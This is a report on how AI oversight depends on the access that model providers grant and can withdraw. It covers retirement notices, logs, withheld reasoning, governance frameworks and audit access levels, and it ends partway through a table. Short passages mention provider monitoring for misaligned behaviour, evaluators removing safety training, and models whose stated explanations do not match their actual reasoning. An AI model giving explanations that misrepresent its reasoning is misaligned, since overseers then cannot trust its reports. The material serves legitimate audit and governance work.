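# How AI governance depends on access to models, and what happens when providers change the terms

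## What access to a model consists of, and who can change it

AI governance covers the rules, tests and procedures people use to keep AI within bounds they can defend. Most organisations that practise it do not own the models they oversee. A provider, such as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, trains a model, controls who may use it and charges for its use. A deployer, such as a hospital or tax office, uses the model and is responsible for the results. Auditors and regulators are further removed from the model, but like deployers they depend on access that the provider grants and can later restrict or end.

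Suppose a bank screens loan applications with another company's model. The bank's software sends each application to the provider's servers, the model returns a recommendation with a short explanation, and a loan officer decides. Several layers lie between the model and the loan officer, who thinks of them all as "the model", and most of these layers can change while the rest stay the same.

### The layers

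The weights are at the bottom. They are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model indefinitely and inspect its internal activations, which is called white-box access. The bank has only black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs and see outputs.

The runtime surrounds the weights and consists of the servers, filters, tools and other software that make up the running service. The bank reaches it through an API, the interface through which programs send requests and receive answers. The provider can remove features from the API. Anthropic removed temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, from the API version of 21 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature either, and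 according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it doesn't return log probabilities. These are the model's numerical ratings of the words it might have written, and they could have given the bank some idea of how close a "refuse" was to being an "approve".

Every request also names a version, using either a snapshot name, which refers to one fixed version, or an alias, which the provider can point at a different one. OpenAI updated the model behind its alias chat-latest on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and it recommends other models for production use. Aliases and snapshot names can look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 as a snapshot.

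Even a snapshot does not fix everything that affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and it acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Some differences matter a good deal to the customers they affect. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. It kept the same model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The fix would have improved the screening system of a bank that sends scanned payslips, but the bank's existing test results would have applied only to the system before the fix.

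System instructions are the standing text placed before each request, which for the bank sets out its lending criteria and the form the answer should take. Deployers who call an API write their own, but those who store them with the provider may have to move them. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its stored prompts and told customers to move the text into their own code. Filters check requests and answers and may block them. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also checks for signs of misaligned behaviour during longer tasks, and these checks can stop a conversation for review. A router picks which of several models handles a request. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that routing, tool access and safety tuning have become part of the effective system, which makes it hard to compare one model with another.

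Several companies may hold logs of a model's inputs and outputs. Webber's *Who holds the keys?* describes a common route in which the customer's system sends a prompt to a product developer, who forwards it to the API provider under the developer's own key. Amazon Bedrock, through which the cloud company AWS offers other firms' models, does not log inputs and outputs by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. If a bank discovers this after its first complaint, it has only the records its own software saved.

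The last layer is the model's written reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer might naturally look there for the grounds of a refusal. Providers mostly withhold this text. Anthropic's API never returns it in raw form. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent models they have to ask for it (Anthropic's *Thinking* lists the defaults). Requests for the model to reproduce its reasoning in its answer may be refused. Access used to be wider. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned only a summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers summaries on request. The exception is gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's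 *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how its operator can expose the raw reasoning.

### Who controls each layer

Control depends on how the deployer gets the model.

| Layer | Provider's own API | Cloud host | Product built on the model | Open-weight model, self-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Provider makes them; host may run its own copy | Provider; product maker picks the model | Deployer, from its own copy |
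| Runtime | Provider | Host, or provider on some platforms | Product maker and its suppliers | Deployer |
| API | Provider | Host and provider | Product maker, where one exists | Deployer |
| Version and retirement date | Provider; deployer picks among current versions | Usually host | Product maker | Deployer |
| System instructions | Deployer | Deployer | Product maker; deployer can adjust some settings | Deployer |
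| Filters and routing | Provider; deployer can add its own | Host and provider; deployer can add its own | Product maker and its suppliers | Deployer |
| Logs | Provider and deployer, separately | Deployer, once it switches them on; host | Product maker; deployer sees what the admin tools show | Deployer |
| Written reasoning | Provider | Provider, through the host | Product maker, within the provider's limits | Deployer, in full |

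When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, either that company or the model's provider may run it. Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry and in one of two Google Cloud offerings. Google operates the other, Amazon operates Bedrock, and each sets its own retirement dates there. On Bedrock, AWS runs a copy of the provider's software in accounts that the provider cannot enter, so providers see no prompts, answers or logs (AWS's *Data protection*). This protects the privacy of loan applicants, but it also means that Anthropic could not use its own records to help the bank reconstruct a decision.

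A host can drop a model before its maker does. The data company Snowflake scheduled the end of Claude Opus 4 for 1 May 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's own date, according to Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. It scheduled the end of OpenAI's two open-weight models for the same day. Open weights don't prevent a host from dropping a model, but a customer with a downloaded copy can run it elsewhere. Hosts can also replace a model. Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose to upgrade when a new default appears, only at retirement, or never, in which case the deployment stops working on the retirement date. When two versions of gpt-4o reached their retirement date on 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments to gpt-5.1 in eight regions where gpt-5.1 had not been available as a standard deployment. Customers there could test it beforehand only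 through another type of deployment.

Buyers of a finished product have the least control over the model they use. In November 2025, Microsoft made GPT-5 the default model in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, and it later removed the switch for turning GPT-5 off (Microsoft, *GPT-5 becomes the default Copilot model*, 2025). In July 2026, it gave administrators 15 days to object before it switched on models that OpenAI runs on OpenAI's own infrastructure (Microsoft, 2026). Copilot also shows users labels such as "Quick Response" where OpenAI's own customers see model names, a practice that Office Watch's *GPT 5.6 Arrives in Microsoft 365 Copilot* criticizes.

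In *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a post on Microsoft's blog, tannerbriggs (2025) advised customers against a brand-new risk assessment when the model changes, because data handling, compliance and the surrounding safety systems stay the same. That is a fair argument for data protection. But tannerbriggs also promises better reasoning and more fluent answers, and a system that reasons differently may sort loan applicants differently, which is a risk a bank would need to assess.

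### Five abilities, and what each one needs

Oversight capacity is what an overseer can do about a model in practice, regardless of written policy. It consists of five abilities: to test the model, monitor it, reconstruct a past decision, correct the model's behaviour, and stop it.

To find out whether the model recommends refusal more often for women than for men with the same finances, the bank can write a few thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the answers. Black-box access is enough for this test, but the bank needs the same snapshot, instructions and settings that it uses for real applicants, a request limit high enough for the volume, and the chance to repeat the test after a change. Providers can also withdraw testing tools. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its Evals dashboard and directed users to another tool, Promptfoo.

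To monitor the model, the bank needs an ongoing record of live recommendations, including the version name, errors and any blocked requests, so that someone notices when the refusal rate changes. It also needs the provider to notify it of changes on the provider's side. Otherwise, the bank can see that refusals have risen from one month to the next without knowing whether the applicants or the runtime changed.

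Reconstructing a past decision is harder. If an applicant complains eight months after a refusal, the bank must find the application as the model received it, the instructions in force that day, the answer, the model version and what the filters did. Ideally it would also rerun the case on the same snapshot, but that may be impossible. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, so nobody could rerun a November decision on Anthropic's API the following July. The technologist Kostakis Bouzoukas, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site, proposes a test for boards of directors: within one business day of a significant incident, management should be able to show with evidence what changed, who was affected and which controls worked. Bouzoukas worries that two companies each hold half the records.

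To correct a fault, the bank can rewrite its instructions, add its own filter or return to an earlier version of the model that the provider still serves. It may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the bank's own examples. However, OpenAI is closing this option on its self-serve platform, where even active customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. The provider has to repair any fault in the weights themselves.

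The bank can always stop using the model by no longer sending it requests, but to do so it needs a switch in its own software that staff have the authority to use. It also needs a fallback, perhaps loan officers who still know how to assess an application without the model. In a bought product, the switch is an administrator's setting, if the maker offers one, and an outside auditor has no switch.

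### The changes that can occur

Providers have clearer rules for retiring models than for other changes, but the notice they give varies widely. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Its schedule gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, which appears to be half the promised minimum. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. When a model launches, Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months later and sends a reminder at least 60 days before that date. AWS gives six months' or 45 days' notice depending on the model, though GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms (AWS's *Model lifecycle*). The cloud company DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice.

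A notice period helps customers only if they receive the notice and keep their access until the period ends. Anthropic emails customers of its own API but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. On Bedrock, once the notice period begins, existing customers may lose access to a model if they don't use it for 15 days. A bank that keeps an old model only as a fallback, or for reopening complaints, could easily go that long without using it.

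The table sets retirement beside the other changes. Its last column is a judgement about which ability suffers first, reasoned from the layers above.

| Change | Usual notice | Ability damaged first |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced alteration | None, or a changelog entry afterwards | Test: old results describe a different system |
| Scheduled retirement | Two weeks to six months | Reconstruct: nobody can rerun old cases |
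| New terms or usage rules | Whatever the contract provides | Test: probing for bad behaviour can resemble misuse |
| Change of control | No standard period; often the public announcement | Correct: promises about fixes depended on the old owner |
| Targeted cut-off | Little or none | Stop: the halt comes at a moment the deployer did not choose |
| Government order | Set by the order; possibly none | Stop: likely substitutes may go at the same time |
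| Closure of a supplier | Weeks or months if orderly, otherwise little | Correct: the people who could repair the model leave |

The retirement policies do not help with the last four rows. A change of control is a change in who owns a company, such as SpaceX's purchase of the coding tool Cursor, and many contracts let a party terminate when one occurs. A cut-off aimed at one customer and an order that binds the provider are decided by different parties, but the bank suddenly loses access in both cases. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 was a loss of this kind.

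A cut-off stops a model, but it also damages a bank's ability to stop the model well. The bank can't choose the hour, finish or set aside the applications in progress, or have staff ready.

### Why providers keep this power

Some reasons for changing access at short notice are hard to dispute. A provider that finds a security hole or dangerous behaviour cannot wait six months to fix it, and both OpenAI and Microsoft shorten their notice for safety, security or compliance problems. A provider must also obey a valid legal order, whatever it promised its customers. To stop misuse, providers need to be able to change their filters as fast as the abuse changes, and Anthropic says it returns only summaries of reasoning in order to prevent misuse.

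Cost is a simpler motive for retiring models, since each old model occupies computers that could serve a new one. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases. It also acknowledges that customers must migrate, researchers lose models they were studying, and retirement brings safety risks. The company has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again one day, but this does not yet help a bank that needs a retired model to answer a complaint.

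OpenAI has cited safety as a reason for showing its models' reasoning only in summary (OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*), and in 2024 it also cited competitive advantage. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the second reason to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on the reasoning, and called the policy "a big step backwards" for people who need to see how a model handled their prompt.

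Contracts give providers the right to act on these motives. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement allowed the company to update its services periodically and required it to email customers if an update materially reduced what the services could do. An update that changed how the model judged loan applicants, without reducing what the services could do, would not obviously have required an email. OpenAI's *Service terms*, last updated on 13 November 2026, prevail over a customer's own agreement where the two conflict.

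How much warning a deployer should get depends on the reason for the change. An open security hole can justify a change within the hour. A provider can foresee a shortage of computers, so a shortage is a much better reason for retiring a model than for doing so on short notice.

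## Finding the access assumptions in a governance framework

Most governance frameworks call on an organisation to test its AI systems, monitor them, keep records and be able to switch them off, but they seldom mention that another company may control the access these duties need. Four questions bring the dependence out:

1. Who has to do what?
2. What must that person be able to see or do?
3. Who controls that access?
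4. What obliges that party to keep granting it?

### How the four questions work

Framework sentences often don't say who acts, so answering the first question may mean rewriting them to name someone. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes the outcome that an AI system's functionality and behaviour "are monitored when in production". For the bank that screens loan applications with another company's model, this might become "the head of lending reviews the model's recommendations every week".

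To do that, the head of lending needs a record of the recommendations and notice of any changes the provider makes. The third question separates the two, because the bank's own software can save the recommendations but the notice has to come from the provider.

Answers to the fourth question differ in strength. A law is the strongest, if an authority enforces it, followed by a contract. A published policy is weaker because the provider can rewrite it, and OpenAI's retirement schedule for GPT-4o already appears to fall short of the company's own promise. Without a law, contract or policy, access lasts as long as the provider finds the customer worth keeping. The obligation also has to be a continuing one, because monitoring needs access for as long as the bank uses the model, and a supplier's duty to hand over a document once ends when it sends the file.

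A framework can secure access only if it binds the party that controls that access, so checking first whom the text binds, and from what date, saves time. Qualifiers such as "where relevant" and "reasonably expected" are also worth checking, because drafters tend to use them where they expect access to be incomplete.

### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The NIST framework groups its outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The main provisions on suppliers are under govern and manage. GOVERN 6.1 calls for policies on third-party risks, and GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency processes to handle "failures or incidents" in third-party systems that the organisation considers high-risk. MANAGE 3.1 and 3.2 extend regular monitoring to third-party resources and pre-trained models. MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms, with people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate"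 a system whose results do not fit its intended use.

GOVERN 6.2, which looks like the provision that would protect the bank when it loses a model, covers failures and incidents. A retirement with 60 days' notice is hardly either, so the bank could follow the wording closely and still have no plan for the most routine kind of loss. GOVERN 1.7 covers decommissioning but is worded as if the organisation picked the date. MANAGE 2.4 is more useful to the bank, which can build its own mechanism for switching away from a model, as long as it has something to switch to. Under MANAGE 2.1, organisations should consider "viable non-AI alternative systems", which for the bank would be its loan officers.

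NIST warns in the framework that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and that people in charge of one part of a system often cannot see or control the others. It offers no remedy and could not impose one on suppliers, because the framework is voluntary. The bank can record the problem under MEASURE 1.1, where organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure.

NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 companion document, covers contracts in more detail. Its suggested actions, reproduced on the compliance site myctrl.tools, include assessing suppliers for the organisation's intended use and writing contract clauses that let it evaluate a supplier's processes. The profile also advises buyers to look for terms that would let a vendor end a critical service arbitrarily, and to test their fallbacks, including manual ones. This is good advice for customers with the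 power to negotiate. Another action, listed in myctrl.tools' *Manage 3*, is to reassess a model's risks after fine-tuning it or connecting it to a searchable document store. The deployer usually makes those changes itself and so knows when to reassess, but a change by the provider doesn't give it that prompt.

NIST also publishes a playbook of practical suggestions. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, lists warning signs in third-party systems, including irregular software releases, sparse documentation and incomplete change management. These are useful to a buyer who has not yet signed a contract, but a bank that notices them two years into one gains no right to better documentation.

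ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for the management systems organisations use to govern AI. Unlike the NIST framework, it can be used for certification. Its supplier controls largely overlap with NIST's. NIST's own comparison of the two documents matches both GOVERN 6.1 and GOVERN 6.2 with the ISO guidance on allocating responsibilities, and also matches GOVERN 6.1 with the guidance on suppliers. Under the ISO guidance, an organisation has to decide who is responsible for what across the life of an AI system, and it needs a process for checking that what it buys fits its own approach to AI.

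The certificate covers the organisation that applies for it. An auditor can confirm that the bank has a process for managing suppliers and has made someone responsible for monitoring model changes. If the bank has assigned that task to the provider, the auditor should ask to see where the provider agreed to it. Without such an agreement, the assignment only records what the bank says the provider will do.

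### US bank guidance after SR 11-7

From 2011, American banks managed the risk of their models under SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued jointly. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

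The guidance applies the same principles to models a bank buys as to those it builds, even though vendors may withhold code, data or methods that the bank would have for its own model. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's design, development data and performance, then monitoring whether it stays accurate and fit for purpose. A bank can monitor the model by comparing its outputs with later outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid. But it depends on the vendor to understand the development data, and the agencies suggest no way to get that information if the vendor declines to provide it.

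More important for access, the 2011 letter advised banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible in case a vendor ended the contract or went out of business, and to have contingency plans in case a vendor model became unavailable. The vendor section of SR 26-2 includes neither. The agencies covered termination and contingency planning in separate 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, but a model-risk team that works only from the new letter will not find a reminder there.

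The guidance may not apply to the loan-screening bank, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies say a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, interprets the exclusion as a judgement that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, not as a sign that governance no longer applies, which fits the agencies' wording. Oddly, the guidance still covers an older statistical credit score but not a language model that recommends refusing the same applicant.

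The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, announced that the agencies would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The agencies do not appear to have issued that request as of early December 2026. Until they go further, a bank that tells its board it governs its language models "under SR 26-2" is applying the guidance by choice.

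### The EU AI Act along the supply chain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only one of these frameworks that binds suppliers. It divides duties among several parties, but its term "provider" can mislead because it covers both the company that develops a general-purpose model and the company that puts a finished AI system on the market. In this report, the second company is called the system maker. One firm can fill several roles, as when a bank writes its own loan-screening software around a model it reaches through an API and is both system maker and deployer.

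The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or rank job applicants. The rules for these systems include Article 25, on the supply chain, and Article 26, on deployers, both of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also rewrote parts of Article 25 but did not change the text of Articles 26 and 53.

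Article 25(4) now requires the maker of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply fully with the Act. The earlier wording listed systems, tools, services and components, but not models. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their weights are open. The amendment also lets authorities impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of this paragraph.

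This comes closer to a right of access than anything in the other frameworks, but it is limited by the words "by written agreement". The Act sets the agreement's purpose and leaves its terms to the two companies, so a bank and a provider with very different bargaining power will have to work out what "necessary" means. The paragraph also does not specify how long a model must stay available. A provider could supply every document and testing tool listed in the agreement, retire the model on 60 days' notice, and apparently still comply with Article 25(4).

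Article 25(2) applies when a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a general office assistant to score loan applicants. The law then treats that company as the maker. The original maker must cooperate, and since the amendment this explicitly includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". But the duty lapses if the original maker has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and one sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do that.

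Article 53 has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must give companies that intend to build the model into their own systems up-to-date documentation that explains its capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own duties. The documentation must include at least the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the formats and maximum size of inputs, and information about the training data. Trade secrets stay protected. Developers of open-weight models are exempt if the licence is free and open and the model does not pose systemic risk. Developers do not have to give the documentation to a deployer that only buys a finished product, so the deployer depends on what the system maker passes on.

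Two smaller changes in the 2026 regulation are relevant to model access. One concerns bias testing. Deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias, but only if synthetic data would not suffice and no other party receives or accesses the sensitive data. A bank that ran the model on its own machines could easily meet the second condition. A bank that uses an API would have to keep the ethnicity records on its own systems, send the applications without them, and match the model's outputs to the records afterwards.

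The other concerns systems already in use. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new dates is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Union did not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, a provider's decision to retire a model could determine when the full Act applies to a system that neither its maker nor its deployer had planned to change. A maker with an exempt system should settle this question with its lawyers before the model's retirement date.

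### One duty from start to finish

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems. A bank counts as meeting this duty if it follows the EU's financial rules on internal governance, so a recruitment agency is a better example. Suppose the agency ranks job applicants with a product that a software company (the system maker) built on another company's model.

The agency must monitor the system's operation based on the instructions for use. If it has reason to think that following those instructions could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. It must immediately report any serious incident it identifies. The agency gives the task to a senior recruiter.

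The recruiter needs the instructions, the rankings over time, some way to compare groups of applicants, the system's logs, notice of any changes, and authority to stop using the product. The agency decides who has that authority, and it can save the rankings if the product lets it export them. The product's maker controls the instructions, the administrator's screens and most of the logs. The provider controls the model version and the filters around it, and may not know that the agency exists.

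The fourth question gives a different answer for each item. The maker has to supply instructions, including, where relevant, a description of how deployers can collect and interpret logs. It also has to design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it. The Act therefore secures the instructions and the means to stop. Logs are less certain. Article 26(6) requires the agency to keep them for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the agency has no general right to have the maker's copies. (Articles 18 and 19 deal with the records that makers keep.)

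News of changes is the weakest item. Suppose the provider updates a safety filter, and the product starts returning blank explanations for applicants who mention a past illness. The recruiter sees the blanks, but to find out why, the agency has to ask the maker, who has to ask the provider. Under Article 25(4), the maker has an agreement with the provider, but the agency is not a party to it. The maker must keep its instructions complete and correct, which might oblige it to mention a large change, but the Act sets no notice period for telling deployers.

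The recruitment agency can therefore carry out only part of the duty on its own. It can monitor results and stop using the product, but it needs a contract with the maker to get usable logs and early notice of changes. The agency should record this need beside the duty, with the name of the person who will ask for those terms. The new regulation also requires the European Commission's guidelines on the Act to cover Article 26, and those guidelines may clarify how much monitoring an agency must do when it cannot see the layers beneath the product.

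### What each framework presumes

The table applies the fourth question to five things that oversight commonly needs. "Left to contract" means the framework relies on the item, or at least works much better with it, but does not require any supplier to provide it. The ratings are judgements based on the texts, and those for Articles 25 and 26 describe the position once the duties in those articles apply.

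| Framework | Stable version | Cooperative supplier | Available documentation | Usable logs | Ability to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF and generative AI profile | Left to contract | Left to contract; the profile suggests clauses | Left to contract | Left to contract, beyond what the deployer saves | Deployer has to build it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Left to contract | Left to contract, within the organisation's supplier process | Left to contract | Left to contract, beyond what the organisation saves | Organisation has to build it |
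| SR 26-2 (generative AI excluded) | Left to contract | Left to contract | Left to contract; vendors may withhold code and data | Left to contract, beyond what the bank saves | Bank has to build it |
| AI Act: system maker (Articles 25 and 53) | Left to contract | Secured, on terms the two companies write | Secured, except for trade secrets and some open-weight models | System must record events; the provider's own logs left to contract | Maker has to design it in |
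| AI Act: deployer (Article 26) | Left to contract | Partly secured: the maker owes instructions, the model's provider owes the deployer nothing | Secured through the maker's instructions | Partly secured: only logs under the deployer's control | Secured by the maker's design duty |

As the first column shows, all five frameworks call for some form of testing, but none requires a provider to keep the tested version running. The frameworks do best on documentation, perhaps because a provider can hand over a document without giving up control of anything else.

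A row in this table can also overstate a particular deployer's access. The AI Act "secures" documentation for the recruitment agency only if the system is high-risk, the duty has taken effect and the maker complies. Anyone who reuses the table should replace each "secured" with the article, the date and the party that owes the duty in their own case.

### Whether frameworks should deal with access at all

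In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue that model access should be a central concern of AI governance and have its own research field. They divide an access decision into three parts: which aspect of the model to share, such as its weights or its outputs; what people may do with it, such as sampling, inspecting or fine-tuning; and which group gets access. These distinctions make the second and third questions above more exact. For example, a framework can replace "the auditors have access to the model" with "the auditors may sample the outputs of one fixed version".

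Kembery and colleagues base their case on the harm that bad access decisions can do in either direction. If a developer releases weights too freely, they can spread worldwide and cannot be recalled. Access that is too narrow can delay safety research and concentrate power in a few companies. Kembery and colleagues doubt that good decisions will happen by default, because companies may lack the incentive to make them, regulation is hard to pass, and countries disagree. They want AI companies to publish their criteria for extending and withdrawing access, partly to reduce uncertainty for groups that rely on it. They also want governments to consider how to help "victims of access retraction".

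That last phrase describes the bank with the retired model, but the paper offers the bank little else. Kembery and colleagues write mainly about whom developers should give access to, and much less about customers who lose access they relied on. They also acknowledge that evidence on the benefits and risks of different kinds of access is scarce, and they add no measurements of their own. Their observation that no major legislation distinguished between styles of access was fair in 2024. The amended Article 25 has since begun to do so in a modest way, by expressly mentioning access for testing and validation.

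Defenders of the existing frameworks can reply that the omission is deliberate. NIST describes its framework as voluntary and "use-case agnostic", and likens it to other risk frameworks that set outcomes without prescribing methods. There are good reasons for this. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours does not need the same access to logs as a bank. A framework that required control over temperature would have become impossible to follow on Anthropic's newest API version in October 2026. Suppliers and buyers know what a given product can expose, and they can revise a contract much faster than a legislature can revise a statute.

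In *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, Pinacho-Davidson (2026) assumes that organisations building on AI services cannot demand the scrutiny they need from their suppliers. Instead of relying on the supplier, Pinacho-Davidson proposes doing most of the checking at the application, where the organisation controls the software around the model and can observe the effects on real users. Testers first run black-box tests for the model's general weaknesses, using open tools that try to provoke bad behaviour. They then use their knowledge of the organisation's rules, users and business to judge how much each weakness matters there. For example, a model that skilled attackers can manipulate may pose little risk inside a closed office but a great deal on a public helpline.

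This is a sensible plan for a small deployer, and it would have caught the recruitment agency's blank explanations. But the deployer still depends on the supplier, which decides how long the model stays available and when it changes.

The argument for neutrality is strong for methods, since a legislature or standards body has little reason to choose log formats for every product. It could still require an organisation to record, for each important duty, who controls the model access that the duty depends on and what would happen if that access ended. Suppliers and buyers would remain free to choose their own arrangements, and the record would take a deployer a few days at most. Some deployers would find gaps that no supplier is willing to close, and would have to either accept them in writing or not use that model for the task.

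## Matching each oversight task to the access it needs

Once an overseer knows who controls the access behind each duty, it must decide how much access to request. A good starting point is the claim it eventually wants to sign. "The model refuses women no more often than men with the same finances" describes the model's answers, so the bank can support it by collecting enough of them. No number of answers can prove that "Nothing in the model's training makes it favour applicants who mention a particular employer", because that claim covers every possible input, including ones no tester would think of.

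If an overseer requests more access than a task needs, the provider may refuse or spend months negotiating. Requesting too little can do more harm, because the overseer may not notice that the access was insufficient until someone challenges the finding.

### The grades between outputs and weights

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an outside evaluator receives into access to the model, information about it, and time. It is for people who test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, but most of its list also applies to a bank.

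Black-box access, the lowest grade of model access, covers a model's outputs. Charnock and colleagues also include versions saved during training, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to turn filters on or off, and the model's raw written reasoning. That reasoning can show whether a model failed a test because it couldn't do the task or because it declined to. It is weaker evidence of why a model reached a decision. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

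Token probabilities make rare answers easier to detect. Suppose the loan model would refuse a borderline application in 3 runs out of 100. With outputs alone, the bank would have to send that application hundreds of times to estimate the refusal rate. If the model answers without reasoning first, the bank could get this rate from the probability of the word "refuse" in one request. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return token probabilities.

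Activations are the values each layer of a model computes while processing an input. An overseer might see the activations from one layer or from all of them. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed, which gives evaluators a better idea of the most the model could do if someone misused it.

Full access to the weights adds gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the answer. With gradients, an auditor can calculate, rather than guess, an input that makes the model fail. Auditors don't need their own copy of the weights to do this. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, they can run any analysis on the provider's machines but cannot take the weights away. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) includes the same category and mentions sandboxed environments and encrypted APIs as ways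 for evaluators to reach a model.

Training documentation is separate from all of these, and an overseer can have a lot of it without access to the model's internals. What a developer provides can range from a list of excluded topics to controlled searches of the training data. This information mostly helps auditors decide where to look. For example, if the documentation shows that an unrepresentative group of people rated answers, auditors know which biases to test for first.

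Time also limits what evaluators can do with their access. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed.

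Charnock and colleagues combine these items into three access levels. The first is black-box access with minimal information. The second adds token probabilities, control over sampling, and fine-tuning. They think the leading companies could provide this level today. The third is white-box access with comprehensive information. In January 2026, they said no outside evaluator had tried this level on a closed model. They based the levels on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

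The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" are too vague for a contract. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues say it requires at least de facto white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, system instructions and records of tool use, but not to the model's internals. By that definition, the bank already has grey-box access. A request should therefore list the items it covers, such as "token probabilities for every answer from this snapshot".

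### What data and computing power can replace

If a provider refuses deeper access, an auditor might make up for it with more queries or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured when this works in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit using only what the auditor could see. They varied the access ℓ, the number of queries n, and the probe's size p, which stood for computing power.

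The score for each combination (ℓ, n, p) is the best that any probe reached. A level curve joins combinations with equal scores, like a contour line on a map. If one curve passes through both "deep access, few queries" and "shallow access, many queries", an auditor can substitute one for the other. If a curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

They applied the method to three tasks and ran each combination 64 times.

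| | Fairness gap | Manipulated responses | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much more often does the model say yes to one group than to the other? | Does the reported answer really belong to this query? | Has the model lied in its reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
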